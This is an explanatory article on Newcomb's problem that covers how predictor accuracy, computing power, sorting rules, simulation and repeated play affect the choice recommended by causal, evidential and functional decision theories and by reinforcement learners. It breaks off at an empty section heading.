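# Newcomb's Problem with Weak or Learnable Predictors: How the Predictor's Strength Changes the Recommended Choice

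## Newcomb's problem and what makes a predictor strong

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should choose under uncertainty. The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

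William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Martin Gardner presented it in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and readers sent back more than 650 pages of letters. Gardner printed Nozick's reply to them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both boxes, and 22 proposed some way of cheating or held that no such situation or predictor could exist. Among professional philosophers, however, more chose both boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%) in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

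With M for the large prize and k for the small one, the payoffs are these:

| The agent's choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | M + k = $1,001,000 | k = $1,000 |

### The two arguments

One act dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays exactly k more in each column of the table. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now will change what is in it. Nozick imagined a version in which the far side of the opaque box is glass and someone has been looking into it for a week, and he could not see that this changes the decision. A friend looking through the glass would want the agent to take both boxes, whether or not she saw money inside.

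The argument from expected return uses the predictor's accuracy, p, which is the probability that the prediction matches the choice actually made. Let M be the million and k the guaranteed $1,000. A one-boxer finds the million with probability p and so expects pM. A two-boxer finds it only when the predictor is wrong, and so expects (1 − p)M + k. At p = 0.99, the expected returns are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Because M is so much larger than k, one-boxing has the higher expected return whenever p is above 0.5005.

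A University of Notre Dame lecture, *Newcomb's problem*, makes the same point with a fairground example. A visitor has watched several thousand people play, and every one-boxer has left with the large prize and every two-boxer with the small one. A bystander would surely bet that the next player will do better by one-boxing. The player has the same evidence, so it is hard to see why she should believe anything different about herself.

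Defenders of dominance accept the record. According to Nozick, they expect to leave with $1,000 and still think it right to take both boxes. They deny that a correlation between act and prize gives a reason to act, and Nozick used an example to show why. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a bent for scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball on the grounds that ballplayers are less likely to carry the gene. The man's choice of career would be evidence about who his father was but would not change who his father was.

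The dispute is over whether the predictor's box is enough like the gene. Nozick wrote that an easy case doesn't settle a hard one just by resembling it, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently. He applied the same standard to the one-boxers, some of whom had written in to say that the problem was equivalent to one in which the agent chooses first and openly.

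### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) generalizes the dominance argument. It recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. An agent who follows CDT holds fixed everything her act does not cause, including the contents of the box. If f is her probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth fM and two-boxing is worth fM + k. Two-boxing is worth k more for every value of f, so she two-boxes. She can also foresee that the predictor will have anticipated this reasoning, so f is probably close to zero.

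Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats each act as evidence about how things stand and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. Her expected payoff is pM given that she one-boxes and (1 − p)M + k given that she two-boxes, so under standard EDT she one-boxes against an accurate predictor. Some refinements of EDT, designed to avoid advice like that in the baseball case, lead to two-boxing instead.

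In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or models that procedure. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which don't affect each other but give the same answer to the same sum if both work. A predictor's good model of the agent is, in effect, the second calculator. So when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines a prediction of two-boxing and an empty box, and it therefore takes one box.

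In Newcomb's problem with p = 0.99, FDT and EDT both assign an expected value of $990,000 to one-boxing and $11,000 to two-boxing. They can disagree when the correlation between choice and outcome doesn't come from a model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case much like Nozick's, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The standard EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes because the lesion contains no model of her decision. Applying FDT therefore requires knowing how the predictor achieves its accuracy, and in particular whether anything in the predictor depends on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for discovering such dependence from observation, and they consider this perhaps the largest open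 problem for their theory.

### What "strength" can mean

People call a predictor strong or weak for at least three reasons, and the three come apart.

The obvious measure of a predictor's strength is accuracy. Nozick specified only "enormous confidence" in the predictor, while Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate 99% accuracy. An otherwise perfect predictor that rolled a ten-sided die and reversed its forecast on a one, two, three or four would be right 60% of the time (p = 0.6). But a single accuracy figure can mislead, because the formulas pM and (1 − p)M + k assume that the predictor is equally reliable with one-boxers and two-boxers. A predictor that always predicted two-boxing would never fill the box. If the philosophers who picked a side in the 2020 survey chose as they had answered, it would be right about 56% of the time, but every one-boxer would get nothing.

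Predictors also differ in computing power. Suppose that the agent is a program that runs for an hour on a large machine before it chooses, and that the predictor has a copy of the program's source code but only a laptop and one minute. The predictor cannot run the program to the end, so it has to reason about the code, perhaps by proving something about the output or by using general knowledge of how programs of that design behave. A predictor that works by reasoning about source code is called a logical predictor. Even with little computing power, it may still be right nearly every time. For example, a laptop can easily predict a program whose first line is an instruction to take one box and stop. An agent with an hour to compute may also be able to work out the laptop's prediction before choosing, a situation known as agent simulates predictor.

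The remaining difference is what the predictor reads. Nozick suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. The student reads a trait, the brain state, which is a common cause of the forecast and the choice. This is the structure that reminded Nozick of the gene. A predictor that reads source code is related to the agent differently, at least for a follower of FDT, because it may be performing part of the same calculation that the agent will perform later.

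A predictor that reads past choices is simpler than either, since it needs no insight into the agent. It fills the box today if the agent one-boxed last time and otherwise leaves it empty. This predictor is learnable, meaning that an agent can discover its rule by playing. It also changes the causal facts, because today's choice helps determine what is in tomorrow's box. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie sorted versions of the problem by how the predictor manages to be right. The encyclopaedia article follows him and places this version among the uncontroversial cases, where one-boxing is clearly reasonable. The predictors at the other end of Mackie's list have been right by sheer luck, and two-boxing against them is reasonable however impressive their record.

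Finally, a predictor may know the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The standard problem has only one situation, so the policy is a single number q, the probability of one-boxing. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a predictor that knows q and predicts one-boxing with probability q. They consider this version more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise their individual actions even though anyone with the source code can predict the probabilities.

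The two opposing arguments now fit into one line of algebra. Under a policy q the box is full with probability q, whichever act the dice then select. The act of one-boxing returns qM on average and the act of two-boxing returns qM + k, so two-boxing is better by k at every q. The return of the policy as a whole is

q · qM + (1 − q)(qM + k) = qM + (1 − q)k,

and this rises steadily with q as long as M is larger than k. The best policy is always to take the act that, for any given policy, pays less. Bell and colleagues use prizes of 10 and 5, for which the return is 5 + 5q.

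Such a predictor can know everything about the policy and still be inaccurate. If the agent tosses a fair coin, a predictor that correctly reads q = 1/2 and then picks its forecast at random with the same odds will match the agent's choice half the time. Nozick avoided this problem by stipulating that the Being leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to choose by some random event.

The predictor's reading of the agent's policy can also be imperfect. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies learning agents that plan for the worst case they consider possible. Its predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability q(2p − 1) + (1 − p), where q is the agent's probability of one-boxing and p is the predictor's accuracy against an agent that does not randomise. At p = 1 this equals q, so the predictor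 reads the policy perfectly. At p = 1/2 it is always one half, so the forecast does not depend on the agent's policy.

A policy also covers situations that never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant, due to the philosopher Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that would take both boxes in that situation will seldom face it, because the predictor will usually have withheld the million on the basis of what the agent would have done.

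### One encounter or many

Philosophers usually debate a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent plays only once. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* specifies that the predictor, Omega, never plays with the same person twice. The visitor to the Notre Dame fair also plays only once, although she has learned about the predictor by watching thousands of other people's games.

In a repeated problem the same agent meets the predictor again and again, and a choice can matter for what comes later. How much it matters depends in part on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward at the next encounter relative to the same reward now. A reward two encounters away has weight γ², and so on, so a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the value

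r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For an agent with γ = 0.9, receiving M at the next encounter is worth $900,000 today, while for one with γ = 0.0005 it is worth $500. An agent with γ = 0 gives future encounters no weight and considers only the boxes in front of it.

The question of whether to take one box or two therefore needs to specify the kind of predictor, the accuracy, computing power and discount factor, and the decision theory being applied. Defenders of CDT, EDT and FDT have mostly argued about a single encounter. Others hold that a single encounter leaves out what matters, and they study what an agent would come to do after many. A further view is that an agent can learn to be predictable by reasoning alone, without having played at all. These camps disagree about whether an agent with a very low γ makes a mistake when it two-boxes, and about whether a slow predictor that reads source code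 is a fair test of any decision theory.

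## A single encounter: does the predictor's accuracy matter?

When an agent plays only once, the discount factor doesn't matter, which leaves only the prizes and the prediction to consider. Under evidential decision theory, the recommended choice changes at a specific predictor accuracy, while causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at every accuracy.

### The evidential threshold

Someone who follows EDT takes only the opaque box when that act has the higher expected return, which is when

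pM > (1 − p)M + k.

Collecting the terms in M gives (2p − 1)M > k, and so

p > 1/2 + k/(2M).

With the standard prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected return when the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the agent gives up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000. At p = 0.51, one-boxing has an expected return of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000.

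The threshold rises with the ratio of k to M. Aryal and colleagues use prizes of 10 and 1, for which one-boxing is the best policy only above p = 0.55. If the visible box held half a million dollars, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxing to be best. If it held a million, no accuracy would be enough. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the ratio should compare the prizes' value to the agent, not their dollar amounts. If each extra dollar matters less to the agent than the one before, $1,000 is worth more than a thousandth of $1,000,000, and the threshold is a little higher.

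Lewis's version of the condition also covers predictors that are better with one kind of player than with the other. Let p₁ be the accuracy with one-boxers and p₂ the accuracy with two-boxers. One-boxing returns p₁M and two-boxing returns (1 − p₂)M + k, so EDT recommends one-boxing when

(p₁ + p₂)/2 > 1/2 + k/(2M).

Only the average of the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers matters. Suppose a predictor recognises every one-boxer but only one two-boxer in a hundred. Its average is 0.505, and one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $1,000,000 against $991,000. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing has an average of exactly 0.5, however often its forecasts are right.

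In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes an experiment in which the predictor's claimed accuracy differed between one-boxers and two-boxers. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. The visible box held 20 points. Supposedly, 92% of those who took only the other box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On these figures, one-boxing returns 230 points on average and two-boxing returns 62.5, yet 35% of the participants took both boxes. The program did not exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do for a million dollars.

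Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. At 60% accuracy, EDT still favours one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for two-boxing, and only the margin grows as accuracy rises to 99%. If one-boxers do change their minds at 60%, they must have had some reason other than EDT for one-boxing at 99%.

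### Why accuracy leaves the causal verdict alone

Under CDT, two-boxing has an expected value k higher than one-boxing, whatever probability the agent assigns to the opaque box being full. The predictor's accuracy can affect that probability, and so how much money she expects, but not which act gets her more. Lewis held that taking the thousand was rational "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be", since whether he got the million did not depend on whether he took the thousand.

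Lewis defended this by comparing Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners in separate rooms may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the $1,000. This is Newcomb's problem with the other prisoner's choice in place of the forecast. The timing of the choices doesn't matter, as long as neither prisoner can influence the other.

Under Lewis's formula, EDT recommends declining even if the prisoners are only slightly alike. A prisoner who declines gives up $1,000 because declining is evidence about what the other prisoner does. Causalists think this is a poor reason, however similar the two are. Lewis acknowledged that some people think it is rational to decline when the other prisoner is similar enough, but he thought their view was the same as the one-boxer's.

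Neal makes the causal case with a predictor that someone could build today. It sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then predicts that each person will choose what others in the same category usually choose. Taking both boxes does not change a player's birthplace or brain size. Neal argues that once people picture the mechanism this concretely, CDT's advice to take both boxes matches common sense.

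A causalist may still want the predictor to expect her to one-box. Suppose she hears about the game before the prediction and can precommit, that is, bind herself now to a later choice. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that she should bind herself to one-boxing. In his view, she will be carrying out a plan when she reaches the boxes and no longer deciding anything.

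Whether an agent has time to precommit depends on what the predictor reads. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a prediction based on the agent's DNA at birth. Her later decisions can't affect the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing even when she plans years ahead.

### The infallible predictor

Some people who two-box at p = 0.99 hesitate at p = 1. Two of the four outcomes in the payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, require a mistaken forecast. If mistakes are impossible, the agent seems to face a choice between $1,000 and $1,000,000. According to the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick defended one-boxing when p = 1 and two-boxing in all other cases. Benford (2010), a physicist who worked with Newcomb, remembers him asking "why fight a God-like being?" and saying that he would just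 take the opaque box.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) offered a reason for thinking that certainty is special. He imagined an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe, who cannot fail to throw a stone if Leslie throws one. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw. He granted that it is not true causation but held that it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. By the same reasoning, an agent who faces an infallible predictor can ensure that the million is in the box.

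*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, argues instead that it is irrational to treat the infallible case differently and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. The arithmetic supports this, since raising p from 0.999999 to 1 adds one dollar to the expected return of one-boxing and subtracts one dollar from that of two-boxing. Followers of EDT were already one-boxing, and followers of CDT still gain k by taking both boxes. Lewis said he would take the thousand no matter how certain it was that the prisoners would decide alike.

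Someone who switches to one-boxing only when the predictor is certain to be right therefore needs a further principle. Leslie's does not obviously provide it, because a double who matched all but one throw in a million would be almost as useful for getting things done.

The infallible case may not even pose a question. One of the predictors Mackie lists has an infallibly correct psychology. With this predictor, the player's character would already have fixed her choice, so advice would come too late. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis because he can't see how a player could be certain that she faced one.

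Wolpert and Benford attribute the whole dispute to an ambiguity between two games. One-boxing is best in the first, and two-boxing is best in the second, where the prediction and the choice are statistically independent. Neither result depends on the predictor being infallible. Neal objects that the second game discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem.

### Modelling the decision and sorting the players

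For a follower of FDT, p is not enough to settle the choice. Suppose that with probability d a predictor runs a faithful model of her decision and fills the box if the model one-boxes. Otherwise it fills the box with some probability g that has nothing to do with her. She chooses as if she were fixing the model's output as well as her own, so the chance of a full box is

d + (1 − d)g if she one-boxes, and (1 − d)g if she two-boxes.

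The difference is d, whatever the value of g. She one-boxes when dM > k, which for the standard prizes means d > 0.001. If the guesses come from a fair coin, then p = (1 + d)/2 and her condition is the same as the evidentialist's. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random. Here d is 1/2 and p is 0.75, so one-boxing has an expected return of $750,000 and two-boxing has an expected return of $251,000.

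In another case, the predictor looks only at dates of birth. Half the players are under forty, and 90% of them take one box, while 90% of the older players take both. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone under forty and for no one else, so it is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. A fifty-year-old follower of FDT takes both boxes, because the predictor does not model her decision and her date of birth is the same whatever she decides. She gets $1,000, whereas she would have gotten nothing by taking one box.

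Her reasoning is less secure if the predictor learned its rule by watching earlier players. Some of them may have reasoned exactly as she does, in which case the statistics for her age group partly reflect the output of her own decision procedure. The problem that Yudkowsky and Soares left open includes how similar the reasoning has to be for FDT to count it as the same.

EDT recommends two-boxing against the age predictor if the agent knows her own age and the predictor's rule. She can then tell that her box is empty before she starts to deliberate, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. Both acts carry the same chance of the million, and two-boxing is better by k. A thirty-year-old would know that her box was full, and would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The calculation that favors one-boxing, by $900,000 to $101,000, ignores the agent's knowledge of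 her age, but an evidentialist has to take account of everything she knows. Schwarz notes that EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason when both boxes are transparent.

For Neal, a problem counts as a Newcomb problem only if nothing the player knows changes the probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice. He criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger for breaking this condition. In the story, an oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger mock her, but she knew what philosophy students usually choose, so she could have worked out that the box was empty and that one-boxing would leave her with nothing.

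If the evidentialist knows that the predictor uses age but doesn't know which age groups favour which choice, her own decision is evidence about what people of her age do, and so about the prediction. Neal calculated what she should believe when there are two groups and p = 0.7. If the groups are equally large and she has no idea how common one-boxing is in either, her probability that the prediction is correct is exactly 0.7 after either choice. If her group makes up only a fifth of the population, the probability falls to 0.631.

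In one of Neal's most lopsided examples, the player is again in the smaller group and also expects two-boxing to be the more common choice in both groups. Her probability that the prediction is correct is 0.769 if she one-boxes and 0.287 if she two-boxes. The average is 0.528, so by Lewis's formula EDT still recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $769,000, compared with $714,000 for two-boxing.

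A player's private knowledge is harder to handle. She may have had an unusual upbringing or just thought of a clever new argument for two-boxing, so she may doubt that statistics about her category apply to her. It is easier to believe she is an exception at 90% accuracy than at 99.99%, where only one person in ten thousand is. A predictor can reduce the doubt by keeping its categories secret or making them very narrow. Neal also cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's suggestion about predictors that read a player's initial inclination. If she can feel that inclination herself, knowing it has the same effect as knowing her age, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

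These sorting predictors may not need to be very sophisticated. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% would. A predictor that guesses each group's majority choice correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it also predicts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger group, it correctly predicts 77% of each. Neal is practically certain that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements would give a predictor an accuracy well above 0.5005.

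### How much more the predictor knows

Lê Nguyên Hoang's *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) puts the point about the player's own knowledge into a single formula. It separates the part of a person that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and the first can be unsure what the second will do. Let q be the player's own probability that she will one-box. The predictor has all her data and more, and starts from the same prior beliefs. It arrives at its own probability ω that she will one-box, then fills the box with probability ω.

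The player doesn't know ω, but she can say what she expects it to be. Its average must equal q, since if she expected the predictor's extra data to point one way she should already have moved her own estimate. Let σ² be the variance of ω, which measures how far she thinks those data could move the estimate. Hoang shows that her probability of a full box is

q + σ²/q if she one-boxes, and q − σ²/(1 − q) if she two-boxes.

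The difference between the two is σ²/(q(1 − q)), so she prefers one-boxing if and only if

k/M ≤ σ²/(q(1 − q)).

The denominator is the variance of her own choice as she sees it beforehand, so the fraction is the share of her uncertainty about her choice that she expects the predictor's data to remove. With the standard prizes, one-boxing is better if this share exceeds 0.1%. Suppose that she is evenly split (q = 1/2) and thinks the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The estimate's variance is 0.01, so the fraction is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and one-boxing is better by $39,000 even though the predictor is right only 52% of the time.

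If she thinks the predictor has no data beyond her own, σ² is zero and she prefers to two-box for any M and k. If she thinks it is nearly omniscient about her, the fraction approaches 1 and she prefers to one-box whenever M is larger than k. The best choice depends on what she believed beforehand about the predictor's extra information. For example, a philosophy teacher who has put the problem to generations of students might well know more than a new student about how that student will choose.

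The theorem does not cover the age predictor, because there the player has more data than the predictor and can work out ω for herself. Hoang finds that she then prefers to two-box, as long as she believes that the final random draw is independent of her decision. The most realistic case, in which each side knows things the other doesn't, remains unsolved, though Hoang expects the same pattern there.

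The formula also needs q to lie strictly between 0 and 1. A player who is certain that she will one-box cannot calculate what to expect if she two-boxes, because she gives two-boxing probability 0. Hoang considers a predictor that has the player's data and hides a prize in one of n boxes, choosing a box that she thinks she has at most a 1/n chance of picking. Hoang proves that she must then expect to miss the prize with probability at least 1 − 1/n, so no decision procedure can guarantee that she picks the act with the highest conditional expected payoff.

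### When the agent may be the simulation

CDT holds the contents of the box fixed because nothing the agent does can affect them. This would be false if the agent were part of the prediction. Suppose that the predictor works by running a simulation of her, complete with simulated boxes, and that the simulation cannot tell that it is one. Then an agent who finds herself in front of the boxes should give some probability s to being the simulation. If she is, her choice settles whether the real box gets the million. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her k as usual. She one-boxes when

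sM > (1 − s)k,

and so when s is above k/(M + k), or about 0.001. At s = 1/2, Cooper and colleagues calculate, one-boxing is better by $499,500. The whole argument uses ordinary causation. The predictor runs the simulation, the simulation chooses, the predictor fills the box, and only then does the real agent arrive.

Cooper and colleagues also apply the argument to the predictor that simulates the agent only if a coin lands tails. Philosophers disagree about how to calculate s, the probability that she is the simulation, in cases of this kind. On one view, finding herself in front of the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin, so tails keeps its probability of 1/2. She splits that evenly between being the real agent and being the simulation, so s = 1/4. On the other view, she should give each possible copy of herself equal probability. Tails produces two copies and heads only one, so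 s = 1/3. Both figures are far above 0.001, so she one-boxes either way.

The disagreement matters only when simulation is rare. If the predictor simulates with probability d, counting copies gives s = d/(1 + d), and the condition sM > (1 − s)k reduces to dM > k, which is also the FDT agent's condition. The other view gives s = d/2, which raises the threshold for d from about 0.001 to about 0.002. When d is between these two values, a causalist's choice depends on how she assigns probabilities to being one copy or another.

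The argument assumes, among other things, that accurate prediction requires simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a mathematics student's essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this assumption by arguing that an agent could use any mental process the predictor failed to reproduce to make choices the predictor would get wrong. Neal agrees only for near-perfect predictors. His sorting predictors simulate nobody, and he recommends two-boxing against them. So accuracy can matter to a causalist as evidence of how the predictor works.

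Another assumption is that the simulation has a point of view that an agent could mistake for her own. Neal ties this to functionalism, the theory that a mind consists in what a system does, not what it is made of. Lewis had already called simulation the predictive process "par excellence" and allowed that the replica could be a pattern of beads on an abacus. He still took the thousand, without considering whether he might himself be the replica.

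The simulation must also care about the real agent's money, because if it wanted only its own simulated dollars, it would have no reason to leave any behind. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that the argument may fail here, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent that cared in this way.

One commenter on the essay objected that a theory that lets a choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The reply was that the simulated choice does come before the prediction, and that not knowing which of two people one is need not be a problem for a causal theory. For example, someone may know from family lore that she descends from a famous person without knowing whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

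Even where all the assumptions hold, one-boxing is not always the recommended choice. Neal finds that if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, the player may do best to choose at random. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to a wide range of predictors, including some that run no simulation, by having the agent consider that she might be the prediction itself. They also find cases in which the prediction jumps as the agent's policy changes. In these cases, no reasonable way of assigning the probability that she is the prediction always makes CDT agree with the policy that would be best to choose in advance.

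A predictor with much less computing power than the agent cannot run her deliberation to the end, so it may not be simulating her at all. In that case, she need not consider whether she is the simulation.

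## Repeated encounters: the case for learning to one-box

The arguments about a single encounter all assume the agent already knows, for example, how often the predictor is right and what it does with its forecast. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, thinks decision theorists should explain where this knowledge comes from. She gave her view in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), a LessWrong post arguing that no formal theory yet gives the right answer to all the standard thought experiments.

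### A model needs a way of learning it

Kosoy called her opinion heterodox. In her view, both academic philosophers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divide an agent's task into learning a model of the world and choosing an act given that model, and then ignore the learning. They also assume that the model has whatever form their theory needs, such as a network of causes for CDT. Kosoy objects that a form of model is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that form.

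Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for learning what depends on an agent's decision procedure. They treat this as an open problem for FDT, which they consider otherwise sound. By Kosoy's standard the problem is more serious, because without such a method it is unclear what FDT's models mean.

Chris Leong, another commenter on Finnveden's post, replied that people can use a model without believing its simplifying assumption. Calculus treats space as infinitely divisible, and its formula for the volume of a sphere works whether or not that is true. But people can check that formula against measured volumes. CDT and EDT give opposite advice about the boxes, and finding out which is the better approximation would require the kind of evidence Kosoy asks for.

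An agent normally needs a sequence of trials to gather such evidence. Kosoy therefore studies the iterated Newcomb's problem, in which the same agent meets the predictor repeatedly and sees what it gets each time. The agent can start knowing nothing about the predictor.

Kosoy gave the same answer when Abram Demski, a decision theorist who debated her at length in the thread, proposed a predictor that is right on the first round. She asked how the agent would know that. The agent might know from having met many similar predictors, but then it would also have learned that one-boxing gets the box filled. The case of the visitor to the Notre Dame fair is less clear, because she can't learn from watching other players what would happen if she varied her own choice.

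### How one-boxing comes to look like the cause

A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries actions, records the rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. Kosoy claims that any such algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the iterated problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money".

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the algorithm has tried each act fifty times. It has received $1,000,000 every time it one-boxed and $1,000 every time it two-boxed. The dominance argument compares the two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, so it also depends on the other two outcomes, $0 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. Neither has ever occurred, so an algorithm that learns only from its record has no basis for the comparison.

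Kosoy finds this notable because reinforcement learning looks at first like CDT. In the learner's model, past actions and observations affect what it observes next, and nothing affects its actions. But "cause" has a different meaning here. The learner comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, which is physically false but predicts every payment correctly. Finnveden thought that reinforcement learning without a model of the environment leads to EDT's policy in most or all situations. For the standard boxes, Kosoy's and Finnveden's descriptions predict the same behaviour.

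A causalist could say that the learner has mistaken a correlation for a cause, like someone who gives up baseball to avoid having a gene. Scientists usually settle such questions with a randomised experiment, so the agent might let a coin toss decide. But Kosoy points out that a predictor can be perfect only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to the agent's random bits. A deterministic agent cannot randomise its choice. If the predictor can foresee the toss, the box will be full whenever the coin selects one-boxing, so one-boxing will appear to cause the money. The agent could find that the box's contents do not follow the coin only if the predictor is imperfect and fails to foresee the toss.

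Learning also distinguishes between cases that have the same accuracy figure. The predictor that looks only at dates of birth is right for 90% of the population, but that figure never appears in the record of a fifty-year-old who plays every day. She finds the opaque box empty whether she takes one box or both, and she soon learns to take both.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post, shows that prediction and causation are exactly equivalent when the predictor is perfect. Its model of the problem keeps track of which policy the predictor foresaw. If the agent then does something else, the model treats this as a logical contradiction and gives no probability to anything that would follow. The remaining possibilities are equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing causes the box to be full and two-boxing causes it to be empty. This holds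 for any number of rounds, so a learner that has this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing to keep its regret low, where regret is the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned.

### Verdicts for different predictors

The agent's patience doesn't matter against a perfect predictor, because the reward for one-boxing comes in the same round. The agent compares getting M now with getting k now, so the discount factor γ affects neither. Demski, who disagreed with Kosoy about much else, accepted that learning leads to one-boxing here regardless of how the agent discounts the future.

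He instead pressed Kosoy on a weak predictor, one with much less computing power than the agent. In the thread under Finnveden's post, she answered that it depends on what the predictor reads.

If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will probably converge to one-boxing, and the predictor's weakness helps. A slow predictor has to use a fairly simple rule, such as filling the box whenever the agent has one-boxed ten times in a row. The agent has enough computing power to include the whole rule among the hypotheses it considers, so it can learn that one-boxing for long enough will cause the predictor to fill the box. Because this is ordinary causation, a follower of CDT who knew the rule could one-box for the same reason.

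An agent can learn such a rule quickly. Both choices include taking the opaque box, so the agent sees its contents every round. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the predictor copies its last choice and 99% to the hypothesis that a fair coin determines the contents. Each round that fits the copying hypothesis doubles the odds in its favour. After ten such rounds, the probability of the copying hypothesis is 91%, and after twenty it is above 99.9%.

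Rules that depend on more past rounds are harder to discover. If the predictor fills the box only after ten one-boxing rounds in a row, an agent that nearly always two-boxes will see only empty boxes, exactly as if the predictor never filled the box. Occasional random experiments won't help much, because an agent that one-boxes at random on a tenth of its rounds has one chance in ten billion of one-boxing on any particular ten in a row. The agent has to one-box ten times in a row deliberately, which costs $10,000, and it has no reason to spend the money unless its hypotheses already include such a rule.

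Demski worried that a learner might never settle on one choice. Once it one-boxes every time, it sees only full boxes, and the hypothesis that it could take both boxes and lose nothing begins to look attractive. The learner may well act on that hypothesis a few times. But an agent that has the predictor's actual rule among its hypotheses will notice that taking both boxes earns it $1,001,000 once, followed by a run of empty boxes.

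Kosoy gives the opposite verdict for a slow predictor that analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices. The agent will converge to two-boxing because its code is the same on every round, so nothing it does changes the forecast, and taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. If the predictor has foreseen this, the agent gets $1,000 a round, while a program that plainly one-boxed would have received $1,000,000. Kosoy doubts that such a problem is a fair test. She later described a version in which the predictor sees the agent's current state, so the agent can influence the forecast by what it computes. She expects the agent to learn to cooperate in that version.

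These verdicts all depend on whether the agent can detect that the forecast responds to its behaviour. Kosoy expects this to be difficult when the predictor responds to the probabilities in the agent's policy, as it does in Bell and colleagues' setup.

### How patient the agent has to be

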